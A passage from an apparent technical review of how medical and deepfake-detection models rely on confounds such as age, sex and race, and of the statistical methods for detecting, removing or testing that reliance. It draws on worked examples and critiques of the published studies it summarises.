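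Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) study this distinction in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, and Askari and Golnari (2026) give a clear example of it in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*. Askari and Golnari trained small classifiers on representations from large pretrained networks to detect findings in CheXpert images. For one network, RAD-DINO, a linear probe recognised sex almost perfectly, but the sexes had nearly the same rate of underdiagnosis. The probe was less accurate for age, with an AUROC of 0.90, yet the classifiers called sick people under 40 healthy 13.6 percentage points more often than sick people aged 60 to 80.

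They then used linear erasure to remove age, race and sex together.

| | BiomedCLIP, before / after | RAD-DINO, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Underdiagnosis gap, under 40 | 16.7 / 5.4 points | 13.6 / 10.1 points |
| Underdiagnosis gap, 40 to 60 | 8.6 / 3.5 points | 6.9 / 5.1 points |
| AUROC of a nonlinear probe for age | 0.82 / 0.56 | 0.85 / 0.69 |
| AUROC of a nonlinear probe for sex | 0.91 / 0.79 | 0.998 / 0.994 |

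Erasure narrowed the age gaps and lowered the AUROC for diagnosis by only 0.01 to 0.02. The age gap narrowed more in BiomedCLIP, where erasure also removed more of the information about age. This is consistent with the classifiers having used age, but two networks are too few to establish a pattern. In BiomedCLIP, erasure reversed the gap for people over 80, from 2.7 points below the reference group to 3.5 above it. The change in the gap between Black and White patients was too uncertain to interpret.

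These results come from three training runs on a single dataset, and Askari and Golnari fitted the erasure on all patients, including those in the test data. The original gaps followed a different pattern on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health. They did not repeat the erasure on those X-rays, so nobody knows whether the improvement would carry over.

Relying on demographic information is not always a mistake. Yang and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, where they would want a model's reliance on sex to match the true causal effect of sex. As with glaucoma and age, the benefit at another hospital depends on whether the association persists there.

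### Demographic shortcuts in brain scans

In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether networks use demographic information by reversing the association between group and diagnosis. They trained networks to detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans in which most patients were of one sex and most healthy people of the other, then tested them on people with the opposite pattern. A network that ignores sex should do about as well as one trained and tested on data with matching proportions. Performance dropped clearly, and it dropped more for recognising patients than healthy people.

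The result for race was weaker. The race analysis included 658 White participants and only 85 Black participants, so the researchers could not create as strong a reversal, and the drop was smaller. They also compared the brain regions the networks used for diagnosis with those that revealed race, and found no significant correlation for one of the two kinds of network.

The experiment shows that these networks will use sex when the training data make it a strong cue, but not how much they use it in ordinary data, where the association is milder. Achara and colleagues did not test whether removing information about sex would restore performance.

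### Distorting the images

A simpler approach is to distort the training images so that demographic cues are harder to learn. In *Drop the shortcuts* (March 2024), Wang, Kuo and colleagues rotated chest X-rays by up to 90 degrees, slanted and shrank them, and applied a fisheye effect. This image augmentation does not require demographic data.

The distortions made race harder to recognise. For Black patients, the AUROC fell from 0.954 to 0.826. Sex remained almost perfectly recognisable, with the AUROC falling from 0.992 to 0.986. Disease-detection networks trained on distorted images also encoded less demographic information than those trained on the originals.

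The study by Wang and colleagues is better evidence that distortion hides race than that it makes diagnosis fairer. They report that the difference in error rate fell by 5% between racial groups (from 5.5 to 5.2 percentage points), 14% between age groups (from 20.8 to 17.9) and 22% between the sexes (from 2.7 to 2.1). These absolute changes are small, and the uncertainty intervals before and after overlap almost completely. The difference in AUROC between age groups grew from 0.114 to 0.125. On brain scans, the difference in error rate between age groups fell from 27 to 13 percentage points, but the test set had only 243 scans, many of them from the same people.

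### The claim that fairness improves generalisation

Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Deepfake Detectors Can Generalize*, make the strongest claim in favour of removal, though for a different task. They argue that making a detector of manipulated videos fairer *causes* it to work better on kinds of manipulation it has not seen. They compared "low fairness" with "high fairness" within groups defined by sex and race, for two kinds of network, and estimated that high fairness raised the AUROC by an average of 0.0235.

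However, "high fairness" in this comparison meant training with more weight on under-represented groups, so the experiment measured the effect of reweighting. Reweighting could improve both fairness and generalisation without one causing the other.

Their full method also standardises the features within each demographic group and pulls together the representations of people from different groups when their videos are both real or both fake. The table gives the AUROC of one detector, trained on one dataset and tested on three others.

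| | DFDC | DFD | Celeb-DF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 0.638 | 0.886 | 0.818 |
| With reweighting only | 0.649 | 0.896 | 0.831 |
| With alignment of groups only | 0.654 | 0.894 | 0.836 |
| Full method | 0.669 | 0.912 | 0.844 |

Aligning the groups helped on all three datasets, and the differences between demographic groups also shrank. This is good evidence that hiding demographics can improve generalisation, but not that making a model fairer generally does so. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison on Celeb-DF, an earlier method designed for fairness had smaller differences between groups than a standard detector, but a lower AUROC (0.683 compared with 0.709).

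Deepfake detection is also an unusually favourable case for hiding demographics. Sex and race do not make a video fake, so any association between them and the label comes from how people assembled the dataset, and a detector loses little accuracy by ignoring it. A diagnostic model could lose more, because age and sex affect the risk of many diseases.

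## Testing whether a model predicts more than the confound

Removing a confound can also remove real signal, so a developer may prefer to leave the model as it is and test it on data where the confound cannot help it predict the outcome. This measures how much of the model's performance depends on the confound, but doesn't improve the model. For example, it can show whether a brain scan provides any predictive information beyond the patient's age.

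### Comparing the model with the confound alone

The simplest check is to train a second model on the confound alone. *Integrating across neuroimaging modalities boosts prediction accuracy of cognitive ability* (2021) reported an R² of 0.246 for crystallised intelligence, which reflects accumulated knowledge, using only age, sex and education. Adding brain imaging raised it to 0.270, an increase of about a tenth. *Prediction of Verbal Abilities From Brain Connectivity Data Across the Lifespan* (2025) also tested demographic variables alone and together with brain data.

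Adding the scan to the confound-only baseline is more informative than comparing a scan-based model with that baseline. A scan-based model can score below the baseline and still contain information the baseline lacks, or score above it without containing anything new. For instance, researchers usually summarise head motion as a single number, but the scan may record the motion in more detail, so a model could beat the baseline just by measuring the confound better. The baseline also needs to be flexible enough to fit how the outcome varies with the confound. If a disease mostly affects the very young and the very old, a straight line in age will predict it badly, and almost any model that can infer age from the scan will look like an improvement.

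### Building a test set where the confound is useless

Chyzhyk and colleagues proposed a more direct test, confound-isolating cross-validation. It trains the model on confounded data in the usual way but tests it on people among whom the target y and the confound z are unrelated. For a continuous confound such as age, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Estimate how common each combination of target and confound is, p(y, z), and how common each value is separately, p(y) and p(z). The method places a small bell curve at each person's values and adds the curves up.
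2. Calculate p(y, z) / [p(y)p(z)] for each person. The ratio is above 1 for combinations that are more common than they would be if y and z were independent.
3. Discard four people at random, with probabilities proportional to this ratio. Then estimate the distributions again and repeat until a fifth of the people remain. They form the test set.
4. Train the model on the discarded people, with their features unchanged, and test it on those who remain.
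5. Repeat the whole procedure with different random numbers to get more test sets, and check how many people these have in common.

Suppose a study has 100 people, and most of the patients are old.

| | Everyone | Test set | Training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older patients | 40 | 5 | 35 |
| Younger patients | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Older healthy people | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Younger healthy people | 40 | 5 | 35 |

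The ratio starts at 0.40/0.25 = 1.6 for older patients and 0.10/0.25 = 0.4 for younger ones, so the algorithm is initially four times as likely to discard a given older patient as a given younger one. In the final test set, a model that predicts from age alone will be right half the time, no better than chance.

The training set becomes more confounded in the process. Predicting diagnosis from age alone is correct for 80% of the whole sample but 88% of the training set, so the model under test may rely on age more than a model trained on everyone would. The test sets also have to reuse the less common kinds of people. In this example, two test sets would share about 31% of their members on average, compared with 20% for random test sets of the same size. Chyzhyk and colleagues found similar overlaps of 27% to 36% in their brain-imaging data. An overlap near 100% would mean that every repetition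 tested nearly the same people.

For a categorical confound such as the hospital, they recommend holding out whole categories, as in leave-one-site-out testing. This may also require resampling if patients and healthy people are unevenly distributed across hospitals.

An isolated test set evaluates a particular model, including any harm from its reliance on the confound. A poor score therefore doesn't prove that the features contain nothing useful. In the earlier worked example, the model trained on confounded data had an R² of 0.33 once age and severity were unrelated, although a model that combined the same measurement with age could reach 0.50. The score also doesn't estimate performance in a clinic, where age and disease will usually be related.

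### Five procedures compared

Chyzhyk and colleagues compared this test with four other procedures: making no correction, regressing the confound out using the whole dataset, regressing it out using only the training data, and predicting from the confound alone.

The first tests used simulated data, for which the right answer was known. In the first simulation, the confound was the target plus noise, and the features contained no information about the target except through the confound. Confound-isolating cross-validation correctly found nothing beyond the confound. Removing the confound with a regression fitted to the training data left a slight but statistically insignificant ability to predict the target. In the second simulation, the features also contained the target itself. Both methods detected this additional signal, but a regression fitted to the whole dataset removed it completely.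 Predicting the target from the confound alone could not distinguish the two simulations, because the relationship between confound and target was the same in both.

The real data came from CamCAN, a British study with 626 participants aged 18 to 88, and from 9,302 UK Biobank participants aged 40 to 70. The models used functional connectivity to predict either age, with head motion as the confound, or fluid intelligence (the ability to solve new problems), with age as the confound. A fourth task used no scans and predicted the income of 8,556 people in UK Biobank from social, demographic and mental health information, with educational qualifications as the confound.

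The table gives the mean absolute error, then the error at chance, which the researchers measured by shuffling the target. The error at chance differs between procedures because the isolated test sets contain a different mix of people.

| | Age, CamCAN | Fluid intelligence, CamCAN | Age, UK Biobank | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6.2 / 16.0 | 4.10 / 6.05 | 4.8 / 7.0 | 0.79 / 0.93 |
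| Regression, whole dataset | 6.8 / 16.2 | 4.08 / 5.70 | 5.0 / 6.9 | 0.79 / 0.93 |
| Regression, training data | 9.3 / 15.8 | 5.59 / 6.04 | 8.2 / 7.1 | 0.77 / 0.93 |
| Isolated test set | 6.5 / 15.2 | 4.31 / 4.60 | 5.1 / 7.3 | 0.85 / 0.94 |
| Confound alone | 13.7 / 15.2 | 4.03 / 5.70 | 6.2 / 6.3 | 0.87 / 0.93 |

For fluid intelligence, the model's error rises from the original 4.10 to 4.31 on the isolated test sets, where chance is 4.60. Most of its advantage over chance has gone, and age alone predicts slightly better than the scan. Chyzhyk and colleagues conclude that the whole prediction came from age, which is a little too strong. The remaining advantage had a p-value of 0.06 and each test set had only about 120 people, so the scan may still make a small contribution.

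The contrast between removing a confound and testing for its influence is clearest for age prediction in UK Biobank. After confound regression on the training data, the model's error was 8.2 years, worse than chance. On the isolated test sets, the error was 5.1 years, well below the 7.3 expected by chance, so the scans contain information about age beyond motion, which a researcher who tried only regression would have missed.

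Chyzhyk and colleagues attribute the failure of regression to signal shared by motion and age. Their own results make this doubtful, because motion alone predicted age no better than chance in UK Biobank, and regressing out a variable weakly related to age should remove little of the age signal. Another possible cause is that the regression formula they give has no intercept, which would distort the features unless they had centred the data first.

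For income prediction, by contrast, regressing out qualifications reduced the error from 0.79 to 0.77. Qualifications alone predicted income better than chance, so removing information about them would not be expected to help. Chyzhyk and colleagues suspect that the regression instead added such information to the features, a problem that Hamdan and colleagues later named confound-leakage. Leakage is plausible here because the task combined a nonlinear model (a random forest) with many categorical features, so the lower error is not evidence of a better model.

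The isolated test was inconclusive for income. The average error was below chance, but the errors varied about nine times as much between test sets as without correction, and the combined p-value was above 0.99. Chyzhyk and colleagues think that qualifications, mental health and social circumstances probably all contribute, and that separating them is hard.

### Shuffling labels within levels of the confound

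A restricted permutation test keeps everyone in the dataset and changes the labels instead. In the example with 100 people, the researcher shuffles the diagnoses among the 50 older people, and separately among the 50 younger ones. Afterwards 40 of the older people and 10 of the younger ones still have the diagnosis, so age predicts it as well as before, but any other link between features and diagnosis is gone. The researcher retrains the model on the shuffled labels, tests it, and repeats this many times with a new shuffle each time. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the model does at least as well as it did with the real labels. A low p-value means the model has learned something about the disease beyond the confound.

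Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding*, simulated a case where confound and diagnosis had a correlation of 0.8. With shuffled labels, the model's AUROC was still close to 0.9 because of the confound. The real labels gave 0.98, and none of 10,000 shuffles matched it. In another simulation, the features contained only the confound. The AUROC was 0.75, but the p-value was 0.59.

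In *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2018) applied the test to data from a smartphone study of Parkinson's disease, using six groups defined by sex and three age bands. Models that detected the disease from walking had an AUROC above 0.81, compared with about 0.7 after shuffling within the groups. When the researchers matched patients and healthy people on age and sex, the shuffled score fell to 0.5, as expected if the confounds no longer help. Weighting the data brought the score closer to 0.5 but not all the way, probably because the formula for the weights fitted the data poorly. The test can therefore also check whether a correction has worked. Sinha and Raamana (2025), in *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think*, propose using it to choose which variables to adjust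 for, instead of regressing out every available variable.

The age bands have to be narrow. If one band runs from 65 to 90 and disease becomes more common with age within it, shuffling labels within the band also removes the link between age and disease there. A model that can tell a 66-year-old from a 90-year-old will then score better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, even if it has learned nothing about the disease.

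The 2018 papers also used the average shuffled score to measure *how much* a confound contributes, and estimated from it that the Parkinson's models would have an AUROC of about 0.66 without confounding. A year later, Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019), in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*, showed that this measure is biased. Suppose the disease has an effect d on a feature, the confound has an effect c on it, and disease and confound have a correlation of r, with both scaled to a variance of 1. The confound contributes cr to the covariance between feature and disease. The average covariance after shuffling is instead

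cr + dr².

The second term is disease signal that the method wrongly attributes to the confound. In the worked example, where d and c are both 1 and r is 0.6, the confound's contribution is 0.6 but the method gives 0.96. Even if age had no effect on the feature, the method would give 0.36. The p-value for whether the model has learned about the disease is still valid, because under its null hypothesis d is zero and the second term vanishes.

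### Splitting the performance into parts

In 2020, Richard Dinga and colleagues proposed analysing the finished model's predictions, which avoids retraining. Priya, Aggarwal and colleagues applied the method to a yes-or-no diagnosis in *Radiomics side experiments and DAFIT approach in identifying pulmonary hypertension* (2021). On each test set, they fitted three logistic regressions to predict the true diagnosis from the confound alone, the model's predictions alone, and both together. For each regression, they calculated a pseudo-R², the fraction of the deviance (a measure of misfit) that the regression removes.

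Subtraction then gives the parts. Suppose the pseudo-R² is 0.20 for the confound, 0.30 for the predictions and 0.38 for both.

| Part | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only the predictions explain | 0.38 − 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Only the confound explains | 0.38 − 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Either can explain | 0.20 + 0.30 − 0.38 | 0.12 |

A likelihood-ratio test, which compares the fit of the regression on both with that of the regression on the confound alone, can show whether the 0.18 is more than chance. The shared 0.12 can't be divided up from these numbers. If the patients are older and their hearts look different, it might reflect ageing, disease or both. Because the 0.18 excludes this shared part, it is a cautious estimate of how much information about the disease the model captures, provided that the regression describes the confound's effect correctly. If risk rises steeply after 70 but the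 regression fits a steady increase in the log odds, a model that only detects age can explain some of what the regression missed.

Priya and colleagues had heart scans of 42 people with pulmonary hypertension (high pressure in the arteries of the lungs) and 40 healthy people, who were younger and lighter. Of the four confounds they examined, age explained the most. The models' predictions added significant information beyond each confound, with a p-value of 0.0099 each time, the lowest possible with 100 permutations. This is decent evidence that the models did not depend on either age or body mass index alone. But the researchers tested each confound separately because each test set had only about 16 people. They therefore could not rule out that several confounds together explained the result.

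### Testing for any influence of the confound

The methods so far can detect whether a model has learned something besides the confound. A model can pass them and still be partly biased. Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, introduced the partial confounder test to detect such bias. Its null hypothesis is that, among people with the same true value of the target, the predictions are unrelated to the confound:

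p(ŷ, c | y) = p(ŷ | y) p(c | y),

where ŷ is the prediction, c the confound and y the target. If c is sex or race, this is the criterion of equalised odds, applied to the model's scores instead of its yes-or-no decisions.

The test accounts for the relation between confound and target by creating permuted copies of the confound that preserve it. It first fits a smooth curve that predicts the confound from the target. It then takes people in pairs and randomly decides whether to swap their confound values, with odds of

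[q(cⱼ | yᵢ) q(cᵢ | yⱼ)] / [q(cᵢ | yᵢ) q(cⱼ | yⱼ)],

where q(c | y) is the estimated probability density of a confound value given a target value. Two people with the same target value have even odds of swapping. A swap that would give an unlikely age to someone with a high score rarely happens. After many swaps, each copy is about as closely related to the target as the real confound is, but has no further connection with the predictions. The p-value is the share of copies that are at least as strongly related to the predictions as the real confound.

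Spisak also provides a full confounder test, whose null hypothesis is that the predictions are unrelated to the target among people with the same confound value. A low p-value is reassuring in this test because it indicates that the confound does not entirely account for the predictions, whereas in the partial test it is a concern because it indicates that the confound influences them. Later studies have used both tests, including *On the replicability of diffusion weighted MRI-based brain-behavior models* (2025), with head size as the confound, and *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* (2026).

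Neither test requires retraining the model, and both work with continuous confounds. In simulations with 1,000 people, when a confound contributed only 4% of the variance of the predictions, the partial test detected it at least 94% of the time. With 100 people, the confound had to contribute about 12% for the test to detect it 75% to 98% of the time. False alarms stayed at the intended rate except when the data were extremely far from a normal distribution. A common alternative, partial Spearman correlation, gave too many false alarms even when the data departed only slightly from normality.

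Spisak then tested models that predicted fluid intelligence in 999 people and autism in 866. All the uncorrected models were biased. One confound that few researchers would have thought to check was the stage of the study at which a person was scanned. Predicted intelligence was higher for people scanned later, possibly because the study had begun to attract different volunteers. In the autism data, ComBat reduced the influence of the imaging centre but left a significant bias (p = 0.009).

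After regressing out the scanning stage or the imaging centre, the p-values were 1.0, which Spisak takes as a sign that the bias had gone. But values this high are suspicious, because an unbiased model should give high and low p-values about equally often. A value of 1.0 means that practically every copy was more closely related to the predictions than the real confound was, which can happen when regression overcorrects. In the worked example, the age-adjusted feature still contains −0.6 times age, so predictions from it violate the null hypothesis. Yet the real ages would have an R² of zero with those predictions, compared with about 0.09 for a typical copy, so the p-value would be close to 1. A developer should therefore treat a p-value near 1 as a possible sign of overcorrection.

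Chaibub Neto and colleagues reanalysed the Parkinson's data and found that, after regression, predictions still depended on age among people with the same diagnosis. They concluded that regression had failed to stop the model from learning about age. The worked example suggests that some such dependence would remain even if the regression had worked exactly as designed.

A model with a significant partial test may still work elsewhere, because the confound may also be associated with the target there, as age is with glaucoma.

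### Strong, numerous and unmeasured confounds

If the confound is strongly related to the target, too few people break the pattern to supply both a balanced test set and the training set. Suppose that, in the study of 100 people, 45 of the 50 patients are old and 45 of the 50 healthy people are young. A balanced test set of 20 needs all five younger patients and all five older healthy people. Every test set then contains the same ten people, and the training set has only old patients and young healthy people. The model cannot learn the difference between ageing and disease from this training set, so a poor score is weak evidence about whether it could learn the difference from a better dataset.

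Controlling for several confounds at once causes a similar shortage. Three age bands and two sexes make six groups, but adding four levels of education and ten hospitals makes 240. With 500 people, that is about two per group, and shuffling diagnoses between two people who are both ill changes nothing. The shuffled labels stay so close to the real ones that even a good model may not score higher on the real ones. Confound-isolating cross-validation also needs much more data to estimate the joint distribution of several confounds, and Chyzhyk and colleagues suggest using only the most influential one. The model's predictions can then still benefit from the others. Choosing the most influential confound can also be difficult, as in the grip strength data, where removing age seemed to make no difference until sex had been removed too.

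All of these tests require a measurement of the confound, so they cannot be used for confounds that nobody has recorded. They are also only as reliable as that measurement. If a depression questionnaire is imprecise, a test set balanced on it may still contain more severely depressed people among the patients.

*When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?* (2026) tries to work around this with a method called DECAT. It selects groups of real patients that differ increasingly along the direction the model uses for its predictions, and checks whether the model's ranking of patients still replicates. In breast cancer data, DECAT flagged predictions of the gene TP53 as unstable in up to 68% of data splits, and predictions of oestrogen receptor status in up to 54%, without using data on the suspected confounds. These rates differ partly because the check had more statistical power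 for some predictions than for others. DECAT also cannot identify the cause of the instability, so a developer still has to work out which unrecorded variable might be responsible and collect data on it.

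## Comparing a model's errors across demographic groups in validation data

A model that passes every test for confounding can still miss disease more often in one group of patients than in another. Researchers check for this by calculating the model's performance separately for each group in the validation data (disaggregated evaluation). Results for small groups are uncertain, and error rates can differ between groups even when the model estimates everyone's risk correctly.

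### A procedure for yes-or-no decisions

A researcher who tries enough groups and measures will eventually find a gap, even if only by chance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software, warns that choosing analyses after seeing the data may bias the assessment. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance, recommends a written plan with subgroups that generally include sex, age, race and ethnicity, as well as disease characteristics, hospital and equipment. A comparison could follow these steps:

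1. Before seeing any results, list the groups and decide which error does the most harm. In screening, this is usually a missed case. For a test that leads straight to surgery, it may be a false alarm.
2. Fix one decision threshold for everyone, using data from outside the validation set.
3. Count the people with and without the disease in each group, and those for whom the model gave no result.
4. Calculate each group's false negative rate, false positive rate, AUROC and calibration, with a 95% interval for each.
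5. Calculate the difference between groups in the error chosen in step 1, with its own interval.
6. Repeat the comparison within each hospital, because pooling hospitals can create a gap that exists in none of them.
7. Examine combinations of groups, such as older Black women, since a model can do equally well for both sexes and all races on average and still do badly for one combination.

Step 4 includes calibration because AUROC does not reflect it. If a model halved its risk estimates for everyone in group B, the group's AUROC would stay the same, but a person whose risk was correctly estimated at 30% would now get an estimate of 15% and fall below a threshold of 20%.

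Counting the people without a result matters because some software rejects poor images. Suppose 100 people in a group are sick, the software rejects the images of 20, and the model detects the disease in 64 of the other 80. The model detects 80% of the cases it analyses but only 64% of all cases. The FDA points out that rejected images may be the difficult ones, and suggests also calculating performance with every rejected image counted as an error.

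The intervals also have to allow for repeated measurements. Three X-rays of the same patient contain less information than X-rays of three patients, so a formula that treats every image as independent gives intervals that are too narrow. One remedy is to resample whole patients, with all their images, and recalculate the error rate each time.

### How small groups limit the comparison

Sensitivity is the share of sick people whom a model flags, or 100% minus the false negative rate. An approximate 95% interval for it is

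p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the sensitivity and n is the number of sick people tested. Suppose a model flags 48 of 60 sick people in group B and 510 of 600 in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people | 600 | 60 |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 80% |
| 95% interval | 82% to 88% | 70% to 90% |

The gap is 5 points, with an interval from about −5 to 15 points. The model may perform equally well in both groups, or it may miss far more disease in group B, so a statistically insignificant gap is not evidence of equal performance.

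Adding people from group A would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 60 cases in group B. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 5-point gap at these sensitivities, a study needs about 900 cases in each group. If 10% of people have the disease, that means about 9,000 people per group.

Checking whether the interval for the difference excludes zero is also more reliable than checking whether the two groups' intervals overlap. With 600 cases in each group, sensitivities of 80% and 85% have overlapping intervals (77% to 83% and 82% to 88%), but the interval for the difference runs from 0.7 to 9.3 percentage points.

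Splitting the data by combinations of groups leaves few cases in each. Two sexes, four age bands and five racial groups make 40 combinations, so 600 cases leave an average of 15 per combination. With 15 cases, the confidence interval for a sensitivity of 80% extends 20 percentage points either way. The formula for this interval also fails when the sensitivity is at or near 0% or 100%. If a model detects all 20 cases in a group, the formula gives an interval of zero width, whereas an exact calculation gives 83% to 100%. Even if no real gaps exist, 40 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level will produce two false alarms on average. An unplanned finding in a small combination is a reason to collect more data on those people before drawing a conclusion.

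A model's errors can be compared across ages without dividing people into age bands. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) fitted two logistic regressions to predict from age whether a model would flag someone, one for people with the disease and one for people without it. They then averaged the absolute values of the two age coefficients. An average of zero means that neither error rate steadily rises or falls with age, although the model could still do worst for both the youngest and the oldest people.

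A coefficient of 0.02 per year multiplies the *odds* of a flag by 1.22 over a decade. Brown and colleagues describe this as a 22% change in performance, which can overstate the change. If sensitivity starts at 80%, the odds rise from 4 to 4.9, and sensitivity rises only to 83%.

### Errors in continuous predictions

For a continuous outcome, the researcher can plot each person's signed error (the estimate minus the true value) and absolute error against their age. The signed errors show whether the model tends to overestimate or underestimate at a given age, and the absolute errors show how far off it usually is. Both plots are needed because signed errors of −8 and +8 average to zero.

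Signed error also depends on the true value. When the measurements are not very informative, the best estimate is close to the average, so even an ideal model overestimates low values and underestimates high ones. Let y be the true value, ŷ the best possible estimate from the features, and e = ŷ − y the error. The error of such an estimate is uncorrelated with the estimate itself, so

Cov(e, y) = Cov(e, ŷ − e) = −Var(e),

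and the correlation between error and true value is −√(1 − R²). With an R² of 0.75, the correlation is −0.5, and the error falls by an average of 0.25 for each unit of y.

This matters most when the outcome is age. If the people tested have an average age of 50, an ideal linear model with an R² of 0.75 will estimate 70-year-olds as 65 on average and 30-year-olds as 35. Its signed error therefore falls with age, which doesn't mean that the model performs badly on older people's scans. If the outcome is a cognitive score instead, a model that has captured all the information age provides about the score will have an average error of zero at every age, so a trend against age reveals a fault.

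The same effect can distort comparisons between groups. Suppose men have an average grip strength of 50 kg and women 30 kg, and an imperfect model can detect sex. It will pull each estimate towards the average for that sex, so among people whose true strength is 40 kg, it will overestimate the men and underestimate the women. Comparing men and women who received the same estimate avoids this problem, because if the model is calibrated in both sexes, the average true strength in each group equals that estimate.

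The FDA lists mean absolute error, scatter plots and Bland–Altman plots among the common methods for continuous scores. A Bland–Altman plot shows the error against the average of the estimate and the true value. Using this average instead of the true value makes the slope shallower (−0.15 instead of −0.25 in the age example) but does not remove it.

### When a perfectly calibrated model has unequal error rates

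Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people. Every person has a risk of either 60% or 20%, the model assigns everyone the correct risk, and a clinic follows up those at 60%. Group A has 50 people at 60% risk, and group B has 20.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of 60%, flagged: with disease / without | 30 / 20 | 12 / 8 |
| Risk of 20%, not flagged: with disease / without | 10 / 40 | 16 / 64 |
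| Sensitivity | 30 of 40 = 75% | 12 of 28 = 43% |
| False positive rate | 20 of 60 = 33% | 8 of 72 = 11% |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.66 |

A disaggregated evaluation would find a 32-point gap in sensitivity, and more data would confirm it. Yet the model makes the same prediction for any two people with the same risk, whatever their group. Sensitivity is lower in group B because most of that group's cases occur among its many members at 20% risk.

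Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that performance normally differs between groups, even with the best possible prediction. They consider six ways in which groups can differ, and the best possible prediction doesn't guarantee equal performance in any of them, even with unlimited, representative data. For example, if social conditions expose one group to more illness, its distribution of risk differs, and average performance usually differs too. A gap can therefore occur without any fault in the model, and equal performance can mean that the model predicts worse than it could for one of the groups.

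### Controlling for the difference between groups

Pfohl and colleagues propose a second comparison that makes the groups alike in some variable V before comparing performance. For group a, the researcher gives each person in the whole dataset a weight proportional to P(A = a | V), the probability that someone with their value of V belongs to the group. The weighted dataset then has the same distribution of V as the group. The test statistic is

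T = performance in the group − performance in the weighted dataset.

In the example, let V be the predicted risk. Group B contains 20 of the 70 people at 60% risk and 80 of the 130 people at 20% risk, so the weights are 0.29 and 0.62. After weighting, a fifth of the dataset is at 60% risk, as in group B. Sensitivity is then (0.2 × 60%) / (0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20%) = 43%, the same as in group B. T is therefore zero, and the difference in risk explains the whole gap.

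Now suppose the model is wrong about group B, and only 8 of the 20 people it assigns a 60% risk are ill. Sensitivity in group B is 8 of 24, or 33%, compared with 40% in the weighted dataset. T is −7 points, so the difference in predicted risk no longer explains the whole gap in sensitivity.

The right control depends on how the groups differ.

| How the groups differ | What can explain a gap in performance |
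|---|---|
| Different features, but the same risk for people with the same features | The features, or the predicted risk if the model is the best possible |
| Different disease rates, but the disease looks the same | The true outcome, if the model does not use group membership |
| Different risk for people with the same features, or the disease looks different | Only the predicted risk, and only if the model uses group membership and is the best possible |

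Researchers rarely know which row applies, but they can use the controls to help find out. Pfohl and colleagues used US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 and who had public health insurance. For insurance, controlling for the features generally left the gaps between racial and ethnic groups unexplained, and adding race and ethnicity to the model improved predictions for nearly every group. For income, the features explained more of the gaps, and adding race and ethnicity helped less.

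A poor model can have a T of zero. Suppose a developer gives everyone in group B the group's average risk of 28%. The model is still calibrated, but it flags nobody in group B and misses all 28 cases. Nobody in group A has a predicted risk of 28%, so the weighted dataset consists only of group B, and T is zero. Controlling for the features can hide a different fault. Suppose a straight line fitted mainly to young people is inaccurate for older people, and group B is older. Controlling for age means comparing older people in B with people of the same age in A, which shows no difference even though the model predicts poorly for group B.

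Medical images create another difficulty, because a network can often identify a patient's sex from an X-ray almost perfectly, which means that the images of men and women barely overlap. Pfohl and colleagues show that when groups overlap this little, the features explain any gap in errors between them, whatever caused it, so controlling for the features is uninformative.

No control can detect a bias that affects the validation data in the same way as the training data. If half of the sick women never enter a hospital's records, a group of women with a true risk of 50% will appear to have a risk of 33%. A model that predicts 33% will look calibrated in validation data from the same hospital. Detecting the error requires outside knowledge of how patients came to be included in the data.

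Pfohl and colleagues recommend reporting the controlled comparison alongside the ordinary one. That seems right, because a gap can still be harmful after it has been explained. The clinic in the example still misses 16 of the 28 sick people in group B. Their argument also assumes that predicting as accurately as possible for every group serves fairness, and a clinic would need to justify that assumption for its own decisions.

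### Shortcut testing

Weighting can show whether a gap is larger than differences in risk explain, but not whether the model's use of demographic information causes it. Brown and colleagues test this by training many versions of a model that encode a person's age or race to different degrees, then checking whether the gap changes with the encoding. They count the encoding's effect as a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance, so a model may use age if doing so improves performance enough.

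Their networks had one shared representation and two outputs, one for the disease and one for age. Multiplying the training signal from the age output by a positive number made the representation encode more about age, while a negative number made it encode less, as in the adversarial methods described earlier. The researchers used 25 multipliers with five random starts each, for a total of 125 networks per experiment. They measured the encoding by training a linear probe to predict age from the representation. For the ordinary model that detected fluid around the lungs (effusion), the probe's average error was 11.9 years, compared with 6.4 years for a network trained to predict age and 13.6 years for always guessing the average age.

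They then calculated the rank correlation between the probe's error and the gap, using the logistic regression measure. A negative correlation means that networks with less information about age had smaller gaps.

| Task | Average age difference between people with and without the condition | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, difference increased | 11.2 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
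| Effusion, ages balanced | about 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne in skin photographs | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.075 |

The effusion results are what we would expect if the test detects shortcuts. They also confirm that how well a network encodes age is, on its own, a poor guide to fairness. Among networks whose age probes had errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, those trained on balanced data had almost no gap, while those trained on data with the increased age difference had a gap measure 24 times as large.

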